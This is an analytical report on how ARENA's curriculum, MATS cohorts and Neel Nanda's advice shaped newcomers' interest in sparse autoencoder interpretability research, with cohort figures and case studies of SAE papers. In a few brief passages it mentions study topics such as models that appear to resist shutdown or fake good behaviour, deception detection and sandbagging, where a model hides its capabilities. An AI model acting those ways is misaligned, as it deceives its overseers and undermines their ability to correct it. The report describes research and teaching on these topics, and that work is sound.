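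Nanda's standard for choosing a serious project had also changed. In 2022 Nanda had selected problems where progress was easiest. Nanda now wanted people to test their methods on downstream tasks, against strong baselines tuned as carefully as the new method. For example, someone who claims to control a model's behavior by altering its activations should show that this works better than changing the prompt's instructions. For throwaway projects, ease still came first, and Nanda told beginners not to look for the best idea.

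This guide is good evidence that the advice changed, but it does little to show that newcomers got balanced advice earlier. Nanda wrote it after the main unfavorable results, some of which came from a Google DeepMind team that included him and McDougall. Anyone who followed the July 2024 note would have moved from the old list toward SAEs without any warning, more than a year before the new guide appeared.

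ARENA changed its curriculum more slowly than Nanda changed his advice. On 30 September 2025, four weeks after Nanda's update, it opened applications for its next bootcamp. The sample material in the call for applicants was the exercise on the indirect-object circuit, and the example final project was to apply the same method to other circuits or improve path patching.

### ARENA's expansion in 2026

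During that bootcamp, in January and February 2026, the list of interpretability topics was the same as in September 2024. Soon afterward, ARENA made the largest addition to its materials so far. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall announced eight new sets of exercises, each taking one or two days, and planned to add them to the main course on 1 March.

Three of the new sets concern interpretability:

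- In the set on linear probes, students repeat published experiments on telling true statements from false ones and on detecting deception.
- Activation oracles are language models that answer questions, in words, about another model's activations. Students learn to use one and then assemble part of the system themselves.
- Attribution graphs map how latents influence one another and the model's answer on a particular prompt. Students write the code to build and simplify these graphs, then learn to use an existing library.

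ARENA had listed linear probes as a topic since at least September 2024 and later gave them their own exercise set. Alain and Bengio's paper on probes was almost ten years old by then, whereas SAEs had exercises within months of the papers that made them popular.

The other five sets form a new chapter called Alignment Science. In one, students study models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow task. In another, they look at cases where a model seems to resist shutdown or fake good behavior, and test for harmless explanations, such as the model having misunderstood the task. The remaining sets cover models that reason step by step, the personas that models adopt, and AI systems that investigate other models. McDougall also added exercises about how research goes wrong, such as working out why an experiment failed.

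SAEs stayed in the course. McDougall split the existing exercise set, which had become very long, into one on individual SAEs and another on circuits made from latents. The exercises on attribution graphs went into the second. These graphs often depend on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input, so part of what ARENA added in 2026 extends the SAE approach.

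ARENA justified the expansion by saying that current techniques can become obsolete within months, and it hoped to hire someone full-time to keep the course up to date. The lack of such a person may explain much of the delay. Writing good exercises takes a lot of work, and McDougall had done a large share of it. Keeping old exercises takes almost no effort, so a course that depends on a few busy people can easily go on teaching a method for a year or more after they have begun to doubt it.

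### How much of the course was about SAEs?

ARENA's reports list topics and weeks, not hours, so any figure for SAEs is an estimate. The table shows how the in-person course changed.

| Bootcamp | Transformers and interpretability | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 2.0, May–June 2023 | 8 of 24 taught days | Not included |
| ARENA 4.0, September 2024 | 1 of 4 taught weeks | 1 of 9 topics that week |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 1 of 4 taught weeks | 1 of 9 topics that week |
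| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 1 of 4 taught weeks | 1 of 11 topics that week |

One of the four taught weeks, on the basics of neural networks, was optional. The other three, 15 weekdays in all, covered interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models, which ARENA added in September 2024. If all nine interpretability topics took equal time, SAEs took up 5/9 of a day, or about 4% of the compulsory time. A full day on SAEs would have been 7%, and two days 13%. At ARENA in the summer of 2026, SAEs would have taken up 3% if eleven topics had split the time equally.

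SAEs probably took up between 3% and 13% of the ARENA course. Superposition was a separate topic, and including it would roughly double the lower figure, but SAEs and the theory behind them would still be a small part of the course. This is evidence against the claim that ARENA concentrated its teaching on SAEs. Interpretability as a whole took up more of the course, with a third of the taught days in 2023 and a quarter of the taught weeks after ARENA rebalanced it.

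SAEs are more prominent in the free online version. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists all 33 sets available in August 2026. Three have SAEs in the title, which is 9% of all the sets but a quarter of the 12 on interpretability. The online version also reaches many more people. ARENA taught 33 people in person in September 2024, and by August 2026 GitHub users had made 777 copies of its materials.

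Bootcamp participants had some choice over what they studied, though less than online learners. In ARENA's third course, which ran in early 2024, only the first two interpretability sets were compulsory, according to the guide ARENA published with the materials. Participants could pick from six others. SAEs came at the end of the optional set on superposition, so a participant could easily complete the course without training one. ARENA's organizers suggested that set for people who liked theory, the set on the indirect-object circuit for people who liked experiments, and the set on function vectors (directions in the activations that make a model carry out a task) for engineers.

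The materials therefore show what a newcomer could have learned at each date, but not what people chose or whether doing the SAE exercises led them to research SAEs. Those exercises took up a small share of the timetable, but they could have had a large effect if they were the ones people remembered, or almost none if the people who went on to study SAEs had decided to do so before they applied.

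Kaieda, for example, chose to start on superposition and SAEs after the two introductory interpretability sets, and planned to do another SAE set next. Kaieda could also have gone on to linear probes, activation oracles or any part of the new chapter on Alignment Science.

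## What program records and surveys show about where newcomers went

MATS's records are a better guide than ARENA's to what newcomers researched, because MATS fellows spend two months or more on a project under a mentor, while ARENA participants spend about a week on theirs. MATS broke down its fellows' work by topic for the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts. The papers that made SAEs popular came out between the two, so a large shift toward SAEs should be visible in the figures.

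### Interpretability's share of MATS research

In summer 2023, MATS had 60 fellows (then called scholars) and 15 mentors. About a fifth of the final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and about a third involved evaluations or demonstrations, which measure what AI models can do or show how they might cause harm. These shares are based on the talks at the end of the program. Some fellows did not present, and a project could count under several topics. The research phase ended on 1 September, shortly before Cunningham and colleagues published their sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper.

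*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Kidd and colleagues, 2024) covered the 63 fellows of the next cohort, who did their research between January and March 2024. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of their final talks, up from about 20% in the previous cohort. Interpretability of any kind featured in 52%, but that figure is not comparable with the earlier 20%, which covered only mechanistic interpretability. The mentors had also changed, and only 7 of the 23 had mentored at MATS before.

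A MATS organizer later said that 44% of the same cohort's research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control, which are ways of supervising models that may be hard to check or trust. The organizer didn't explain why the interpretability figure was lower than 52%, but the two figures probably count different things. A talk that features interpretability may also cover other topics, whereas the organizer's percentages look like shares of a single total.

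Suppose 13 of 25 talks featured interpretability, and four of those 13 were equally about evaluations. Counting all 13 in full would put interpretability's share at 52%. Counting half of each mixed talk toward evaluations instead would reduce that share to 11 of 25, or 44%.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mechanistic interpretability | All interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | About 20% of final projects | No figure |
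| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 37% of talks | 52% of talks, or 44% of research |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | No figure | 35% of research (planned) |

MATS grew to 98 fellows in summer 2025, but its summary of that cohort has no breakdown by topic.

None of these figures measures work on SAEs specifically, because interpretability and mechanistic interpretability are both much wider categories. The research MATS lists for its summer 2024 cohort includes several papers on SAEs, but also a study of how a network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. If MATS counted SAE projects as mechanistic interpretability, SAEs featured in at most 37% of the winter talks, but they could have been most of the mechanistic interpretability work or a small part of it.

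### How MATS chose mentors and fellows

MATS chose its mentors first, and they then picked their own fellows. Researchers who wanted to mentor submitted an expression of interest. MATS's leadership considered how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could open up a new direction. The leadership then decided how many fellows each mentor could take. MATS let mentors pick the fellows because it thought they could best judge who would contribute to their projects.

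The list of mentors had largely settled which topics were available before anyone applied. Fellows still had some freedom within a stream. In summer 2023, about a quarter said they had total creative control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest were in between.

MATS had little room to balance topics in 2023 because it accepted almost everyone who offered to mentor, turning away only about two people for the summer program. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and MATS ended up with 57 mentors, so its own preferences shaped the mix of topics much more than before.

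In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and individual mentors' rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Most mentors set demanding tasks of their own. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show their progress. Few people would do that unless they were already interested in the subject, and many who did would have needed the free tutorials to make progress. Nanda's stream is therefore weak evidence of what typical newcomers would choose.

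### Nanda's training phase

For winter 2023–24, Nanda admitted 30 candidates to a remote training phase. MATS described it as a month-long curriculum, but its two parts came to about five weeks. In the first three weeks, Nanda did research live and lectured on core techniques and SAEs, while the candidates brainstormed open problems, wrote code in pairs and met in reading groups. They read four papers, including Bricken and colleagues' study of SAEs, and had a discussion group on whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all.

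In the last two weeks the candidates did a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose fellows mainly on the results. Ten of the 30 went on to the research phase, where the pairs continued their sprint projects. Candidates therefore had a reason to choose projects that Nanda would find promising, so his taste could influence the research even when nobody was assigned a topic.

Another 14 people took part as auditors, knowing they couldn't continue. As many as 44 people may therefore have received the training, more than four times the number who joined the stream. Jay Bailey, who had turned Nanda's problem list into a shared spreadsheet, did the training a year earlier but didn't get a place. Bailey said it still helped in deciding whether to pursue mechanistic interpretability long term.

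Nanda's stream is the clearest case in MATS's records of a program teaching newcomers about SAEs. Its ten fellows made up 16% of the cohort, when the average mentor had about three. But the lectures came after the two founding SAE papers, and the reading list also covered circuits and superposition, so the teaching could have strengthened an existing interest in SAEs but did not create it.

### Did MATS favor projects with clear feedback?

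When MATS published its summer 2023 figures, a reader objected that evaluations and mechanistic interpretability took up too much of the program. The reader worried that MATS was favoring projects with quick, easily judged results over more speculative and neglected work. When asked for a better mix, the reader suggested perhaps half those shares or less, especially for evaluations.

A MATS organizer disagreed. The program was mainly for research on AI systems like current ones, and the organizer thought projects that frequently "touch reality" often had the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. MATS had also supported more speculative research that summer, including theories of how agents reason and studies of conflict and cooperation between AI systems. The organizer acknowledged that funders' preferences partly determined the choice of mentors, and asked for introductions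 to funders who would support riskier bets.

The organizer's examples show that people at MATS did other kinds of work, but not how many. MATS's own surveys also lend some support to the reader's worry. After the summer program, 75% of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. Someone who has two months and needs to publish has good reason to pick a project that is likely to produce a clear result. The share was lower in the winter cohort, though still over 60%, and MATS thought these fellows had focused more deliberately on publishable work.

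However, the pressure to publish isn't specific to SAEs, and evaluations took a larger share than mechanistic interpretability that summer. A project can also test its ideas empirically without comparing its method with a simpler one, such as a linear probe.

### The plan to reduce interpretability's share

MATS warned that supporting too many mentors with the same style of research might unintentionally steer the composition of the technical AI safety field. It estimated that the field had about 500 researchers, compared with about 60 fellows in one cohort. If 44% of the winter cohort's 63 fellows worked on interpretability, that is about 28 people, or between 5% and 6% of the field's size. Two such cohorts a year would add about 11%, if all the fellows were new to the field and stayed in it.

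MATS concluded after its winter program that mechanistic interpretability had been relatively overrepresented. For summer 2024, it planned to have 35% of its research on interpretability, down from 44%, and 27% on oversight and control, up from 17%. It announced this change in May 2024, well before the unfavorable SAE results of 2025. MATS said it wanted a balanced portfolio and did not cite any failure of the method.

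The number of people rose slightly even though their share fell, because the program was growing. MATS had about 90 fellows that summer, and 35% of them is about 32, up from 28 in the previous cohort. The smaller share still fits Kitcher's model, in which the leading method's share should shrink as a community grows.

One mentor made a rough count of how far the plan had gone. The share of mentors working on mechanistic interpretability fell from about 8 of 23 (35%) in the winter to 11 of 39 (28%) in the summer. Nanda replied that the number of fellows matters much more than the number of mentors, since streams vary so much in size. The objection is fair, because the count gives a mentor with one fellow the same weight as Nanda, who had ten.

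### ARENA's applicants and their favorite topics

Starting in spring 2025, ARENA asked participants at the end of each bootcamp to name their favorite part of the curriculum. Interpretability was popular, but more than half of the participants chose it at only one bootcamp.

| Bootcamp | Applications | Participants | Favored mechanistic interpretability | Favored reinforcement learning | Favored evaluations |
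|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | About 350 | 33 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| April–May 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| September–October 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| January–February 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The remaining participants chose the introductory week on neural networks or the final project. In ARENA's spring 2025 bootcamp, interpretability and the final project got eight votes each. Across the four bootcamps with figures, 36% of participants (40 of 110) chose interpretability and 25% chose reinforcement learning.

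In ARENA's early 2026 bootcamp, 15 of 29 participants chose interpretability, compared with 31% in the other three bootcamps combined. The difference may be due to chance. If 31% is the usual rate, at least 15 people in a group of 29 would choose interpretability about 1.5% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in four bootcamps is about 6%. The peak also came after the unfavorable SAE results of 2025, and SAEs were only one of nine topics that week, so participants may well have been voting for the exercises on building transformers or finding circuits.

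Participants disagreed about how much interpretability they wanted. After ARENA's autumn 2025 bootcamp, eight people thought the program had been too short, and a common reason was that the interpretability material could have filled two weeks. In mid-2026, one participant asked ARENA whether it should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing.

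Applications rose from about 280 to 571 in under a year, but they were for the whole course, so the rise doesn't show how many applicants came for interpretability. Not all of the applicants were newcomers, either. In mid-2026, 8 of the 26 participants already worked in AI safety or were doing a fellowship in it.

### What the self-ratings are worth

ARENA also asked participants to rate their skills out of ten before and after the course. In mid-2026, the average rating rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for mechanistic interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. Evaluations had the largest gain of the three main subjects in all four bootcamps from spring 2025, yet few people named it as their favorite. Participants evidently did not choose favorites only by how much they felt they had improved.

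These ratings are a poor measure of skill, because people who know little about a subject often can't tell how much they have left to learn. A participant might give a rating of 4 at the start and 6 at the end, but realize along the way that the first rating should have been 2. The survey would record a gain of two points, though the participant would now call it four. Some participants in autumn 2025 pointed out this problem to ARENA.

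In early 2026 ARENA asked participants how accurate their first self-ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right. In mid-2026 most thought they had been about right, and only two said too high. The errors had no consistent direction, so ARENA could not correct for them. The answers also depended on participants' memory and on their wish to feel they had learned something.

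Even accurate ratings would not show what the course added. Participants in mid-2026 estimated that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the interpretability week's material on their own. One of them told ARENA that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than faster learning. Without ARENA, that person might not have studied interpretability, while others might have done the same exercises at home.

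### Push from the programs or pull from applicants?

A program can draw people to a subject by teaching it or offering mentors who work on it, but it can also admit people who already want to study it. Interpretability attracted more interest than any other area among 1,331 people who had applied for MATS's summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 programs, and among 54 potential mentors. MATS planned to cut interpretability's share despite its applicants' preferences.

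But people had often met the programs' materials before they applied. Someone who read Nanda's posts in 2023, worked through ARENA's exercises and then applied to Nanda's stream would already be strongly interested in interpretability. MATS would see this as pull, even though earlier teaching had helped produce it. O'Rourke and McDougall's belief that programs like ARENA had made interpretability popular fits this explanation, which MATS's applicant survey can't rule out.

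Jobs were another attraction. When 23 fellows in the winter cohort were asked which organizations they most wanted to meet at a career fair, they named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI most often. Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, thought this was reasonable for people interested in interpretability, because the labs had some of the best teams. One commenter suspected that people wanted to work at the labs because of the research there, but also chose that research because they wanted to work at the labs. If so, the labs' choice to work on SAEs could have drawn newcomers to the topic whatever the programs taught.

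The same commenter argued that MATS could have a very different cohort if it chose different mentors and applicants. ERA, another fellowship, planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on AI governance or the technical questions behind it. A MATS organizer replied that mentors in that area were hard to find. MATS had approached 25 governance researchers for its next two programs, and seven had expressed interest. Programs could therefore choose which subjects to emphasize, but the supply of mentors limited how quickly MATS could change.

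### The missing comparison group

None of the MATS or ARENA cohorts had a comparison group, so their records can't show what the same people would have researched without the program. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in early to mid-2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) or control (limiting the harm if they don't). Interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue with research, but MATS gave no number.

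Because the response rate was low, the true share of alumni doing such work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Of about 157 alumni, 56 said they were doing it. The lower figure assumes that none of the alumni who didn't respond were, and the higher figure assumes that all of them were. Everyone in the survey had also joined MATS before the SAE papers came out, so the survey doesn't cover what later fellows did.

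Some questions were about what would have happened without the program. In the alumni survey, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have existed without MATS. In winter 2023–24, 24% of fellows thought they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% thought they would have worked at a technology company outside the field. These answers suggest that MATS brought some people into safety research and helped others do more of it. Neither question was about topic, so the data don't distinguish fellows who would have studied SAEs on their own from those who would have studied something else.

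Rejected applicants would make a better comparison. In the winter, MATS turned down more than 360 people, some of whom had perfect scores on its coding test. Researchers could match accepted and rejected applicants who had similar scores and the same research interests when they applied, then look up what both groups published over the next two years. If the accepted group worked on SAEs much more often, the program probably had an effect. Matching on prior interests is essential because the comparison would otherwise mostly reflect the mentors' preference for people who already liked their subject.

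Nanda's training phase comes closest to such a comparison, since 10 of the 30 candidates became fellows and 20 did not, but these groups are very small. For example, 6 of the 10 fellows and 8 of the 20 others might have later worked on SAEs. Even if the fellowship made no difference, a gap at least that large in the fellows' favor would occur by chance about 26% of the time. All 30 had attended the same lectures on SAEs, so the comparison would cover only the mentoring that followed. Measuring the effect of the lectures would require following up the applicants Nanda rejected before the training began.

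## What newcomers in the programs produced

MATS's figures don't separate work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from other interpretability research, so individual projects better show what its fellows did with SAEs. The four cases here are a software library, a research sprint, a series of three papers and a benchmark. Neel Nanda mentored or wrote papers with people in all four, so they represent the work around one mentor better than they represent MATS as a whole.

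### Joseph Bloom and SAELens

Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics and joined Nanda's stream for the winter 2023–24 cohort. MATS credits Bloom with maintaining TransformerLens and writing SAELens, an open-source library for training and running SAEs. Bloom now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team recently published work on detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is.

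SAELens let newcomers train SAEs without writing the training code. Researchers in a later MATS cohort added newer kinds of SAE to the library, so others could try those too. A shared library reduces the work needed for every further SAE project, including projects that test SAEs critically, but not for projects on alternatives to SAEs.

Bloom, a former MATS fellow who helped spread SAEs, also mentored at LASR, another research program for newcomers, where the work led to *A Is for Absorption*, a paper about a systematic fault in SAEs. It's unclear how much of this MATS caused. Its profile of Bloom doesn't indicate whether the work on TransformerLens came before the fellowship. If it did, Nanda had picked someone already well established in the subject.

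### A circuit in Gemma 9B

A sprint in Nanda's training phase a year later grew into *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) posted in January. The four, including Callum McDougall of ARENA, wanted to find circuits made of SAE latents in Google's Gemma 9B, a fairly large model with about nine billion weights.

An earlier method put three SAEs in every layer. A model with 80 layers would need 240 of them, and their reconstruction errors would add up. The sprint group used only four SAEs, about ten layers apart. They trained an on/off switch for each latent to keep as few latents as possible while preserving the model's preference for the right answer. They replaced the value of each latent that was off with its average for that position in the prompt. One of the resulting circuits kept 95% of the model's performance on the task with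 fewer than 20 latents.

One task gave Gemma a Python dictionary that listed people's ages by name and had it predict the result of looking up a name. If the name is missing, Python prints an error message. The circuit relied heavily on latents that respond to repeated words, which suggested that Gemma's prediction depended on whether the name had appeared before, not on whether it was in the right place. To test this, the group swapped the names and ages, so that looking up "Ethan" should produce an error even though "Ethan" appears in the dictionary. Gemma gave a 66% probability to "1", the start of an age, and 8% to the start of the error message.

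This is a real weakness, and the group found it by reading the circuit. But they didn't check whether someone could have found it just as quickly by trying odd dictionaries. They also didn't train the same switches on neurons, which would have shown whether the SAEs contributed anything. A reader suggested that comparison, and the group said they wanted to run it. Another reader objected that the work had no downstream application, then withdrew the objection because of the dictionary bug. That reader had actually wanted to see the method beat one from outside interpretability, but thought that was probably too much to ask of an incremental project. Nanda later set this standard for serious projects.

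The method also shows which information matters, but not where the model computes it. In the indirect-object task, every name needed its own latent in all four SAEs just to reach the end of the model, so those circuits were large and hard to read.

### A small change to the training method

Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask joined Nanda's stream in summer 2024. One of their projects improved on TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) let the number vary between tokens but kept the average at k.

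Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two tokens. Three latents have the values 5, 4 and 3 on the first token, and 2, 1 and 0.5 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the whole batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others.

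BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 Small, they also did better than JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent learns its own threshold. On Gemma, they reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU SAEs but disturbed the model's predictions more, except in the sparsest setting.

The three thanked MATS for facilitating the project. They didn't test whether the latents were easier to understand or more useful in practice, so this was a technical refinement of an existing method. The refinement was still in use in 2026, when *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* used it for every SAE and *VFUSE* used it in a search for features of toxins and virus proteins.

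### Comparing SAEs of different sizes

Bussmann and Leask also asked whether SAEs find the right parts of a network. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would discover a network's canonical units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines these units as a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

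The project began with *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a July 2024 report by Bussmann and Leask. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, including one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. For each latent in the larger SAE, they looked for the most similar latent in the smaller one. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

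In the two-entry network from earlier, suppose the smaller SAE has latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the larger SAE has one with direction (0.6, 0.8). Its similarities to the smaller SAE's latents are 0.6 and 0.8. Bussmann and Leask set the cutoff at 0.7, so the larger SAE's latent would count as a version of one the smaller SAE already had. They called such latents reconstruction latents, and called those whose highest similarity was at or below the cutoff novel latents.

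They then added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller SAE, one at a time, and checked whether its reconstruction error fell.

| Latent in the larger SAE | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents together to the smaller SAE cut the error by almost 10%, because they captured information it lacked. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only 0.35.

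Adding reconstruction latents usually made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. In the two-entry network, the smaller SAE can already rebuild (1.2, 1.6) from its two latents. Adding the third latent at strength 2 would produce (2.4, 3.2), double the correct value. The fix is to remove the old latents when adding the new one. Leask and colleagues did this in steps, going from 768 latents to 12,288. They first added the novel latents, then swapped the related groups, and both steps improved the reconstruction on average.

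The cutoff is rough. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma after looking at the results, and about a third of the reconstruction latents in the table also reduced the error. But moving the cutoff wouldn't change the main result, since hundreds of latents in the larger SAE clearly added something new.

### Splitting latents into smaller ones

A bigger SAE may not solve the problem, because it may combine features that belong apart as well as add missing ones. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could learn nine, one for every combination, and use only one for the same square. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, even if the network handles color and shape separately.

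To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German words, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

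The examples might not have been typical, so the group tested 1,000 latents with GPT-4o-mini. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of size 3,072, which suggests that larger SAEs partly learn combinations of features that smaller ones already represent.

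The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decompositions leave out a lot. GPT-2 may treat Einstein as a single unit even though people can interpret the pieces. The group studied two language models and no very large SAEs.

Their evidence still makes it hard to believe that an SAE of any one size will yield a complete list of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommended looking for other ways to find such a list, or choosing the SAE size that works best for the task. MATS names three of the authors, Leask, Bussmann and Michael Pearce, as its fellows. EleutherAI, a research group outside the program, later cited the meta-SAE result as a sign that the features SAEs find can be somewhat arbitrary.

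### What Matryoshka training was meant to fix

As SAEs get larger, their general latents can also develop gaps. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general one no longer responded to the name. Anyone using the general latent to find female characters would therefore miss Lily without knowing it. *A Is for Absorption* describes this fault, which is called feature absorption.

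The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "female" has the direction (1, 0) and "Lily" has (0, 1), so the name produces the activation (1, 1). Two latents at strength 1 rebuild this at a penalty of 2λ. If the Lily latent turns to (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the activation by itself at strength 1.41. The female latent then switches off for the name, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ.

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, penalizes this more heavily. The SAE contains several dictionaries, each one inside the next. Each dictionary must rebuild the activation using only its own latents, and training minimizes the sum of their errors. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the female latent. On "Lily", that latent rebuilds (1, 0) at strength 1, for a squared error of 1. If it switches off, the dictionary rebuilds (0, 0) and the error rises to 2. This increase outweighs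 the reduction in the sparsity penalty unless λ is large, so the female latent stays on and the Lily latent only has to add what is specific to Lily.

The group trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with the smallest dictionary at 2,048. They compared them with other designs, including BatchTopK. These are the results with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
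|---|---|---|
| Rate of feature absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to identify a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer and reconstruction was slightly worse, but absorption was much rarer. The absorption test used words' first letters and needed linear probes to establish which direction in the activations represented each letter. It shows that one SAE captured those concepts more cleanly than another, but not that an SAE finds them better than a probe does.

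Bussmann and colleagues concluded that other apparent problems with SAEs might also have simple solutions. This is more optimistic than the canonical-units paper of a month earlier, which Bussmann and Nanda also co-wrote, but the two are compatible if SAEs can be useful without finding a network's true parts. Matryoshka training was only a partial fix, since it does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

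The group credited two funders, Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support, but not MATS, so this is probably best seen as later work by a former fellow. This recent newcomer had helped develop the method, and Google DeepMind then used a version of it for its own set of SAEs, as *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains.

### SAEBench

Developers of new SAEs mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every activation its own latent, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it.

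SAEBench has eight tests, covering reconstruction, how easy the latents are to describe, whether they match known concepts, and whether they separate different concepts. In one, researchers alter latents to change a model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, then check that its answer for the language spoken there is still French. Another starts with a classifier meant to recognize professions that learned to rely on gender. Researchers switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions.

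The group trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs. At typical levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, even though they did slightly worse on the usual reconstruction measure. Better scores on that measure did not reliably lead to better results elsewhere. This was a problem for much of the SAE research of 2024, which had relied on the measure to argue for designs such as BatchTopK.

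Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that baselines beat SAEs on several tests, but they designed SAEBench mainly to compare SAEs with each other. A researcher could use it to choose the best SAE for a task and still not know whether another method would work better. The title of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) suggests that even its rankings of SAEs have been questioned.

SAEBench had 15 authors from several organizations. Bloom was one of five joint lead authors and worked at Decode Research with two of the others. MATS reports that one of its scholars co-founded Decode Research to build interpretability tools. Nanda, McDougall and a member of MATS's staff were also authors. SAEBench therefore came more from a network that MATS had helped build than from a single fellowship project.

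### Projects that did not use SAEs

Other MATS fellows worked on changing a model's behavior by adding to its activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, which came out in August 2023 and is featured on MATS's research page, had three fellows among its authors. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If the activations were (2, 1) for "Love" and (0, 1) for "Hate", the difference would be (2, 0). Adding this difference to the activations on a new prompt makes the answer more positive. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no dictionary, and it was very good at making negative text positive and toxic text milder.

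Nina Panickssery worked on a similar method for the Llama 2 models as a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023. The resulting paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at a major language-processing conference in 2024, and Panickssery joined Anthropic. These fellows did well without SAEs, but they began before the SAE papers of autumn 2023, so their success doesn't show whether later newcomers still felt free to work on other methods.

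In 2024, Nanda and Panickssery co-wrote *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, whose title states its finding. Researchers close to the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were therefore still getting important results from a single direction in the activations after SAEs had become popular.

### How much of the work was about SAEs?

Successful projects can't show how common SAE research was among newcomers, because most failed sprints left no papers. Nobody knows, either, what Bussmann or Bloom would have studied without Nanda. A full list of fellows' papers would at least settle how common SAE research was. MATS reports more than 200 papers from 527 researchers, but its research page shows only featured and recent ones, and there seems to be no public count of its SAE papers by year.

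Nanda's own publications are a rough substitute. The table uses the list in ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* and counts a paper as SAE work if its title mentions sparse autoencoders. The last column also counts papers whose titles mention transcoders, crosscoders (SAEs that learn one dictionary for several layers or models) or sparse feature circuits. Multiple versions of a paper from the same year count once, and a paper that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 counts once in each year.

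| Year | Papers | Title names SAEs | Including related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 2025 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026, one conference only | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by titles, the share of Nanda's papers on SAEs and related methods rose from zero to about half. The true share may be higher, because some papers use SAEs without naming them in the title. The list also includes research with colleagues at Google DeepMind, and papers often come out months after the work. Many of the papers from 2024 and 2025 were still about other subjects, such as the refusal direction and how models reason.

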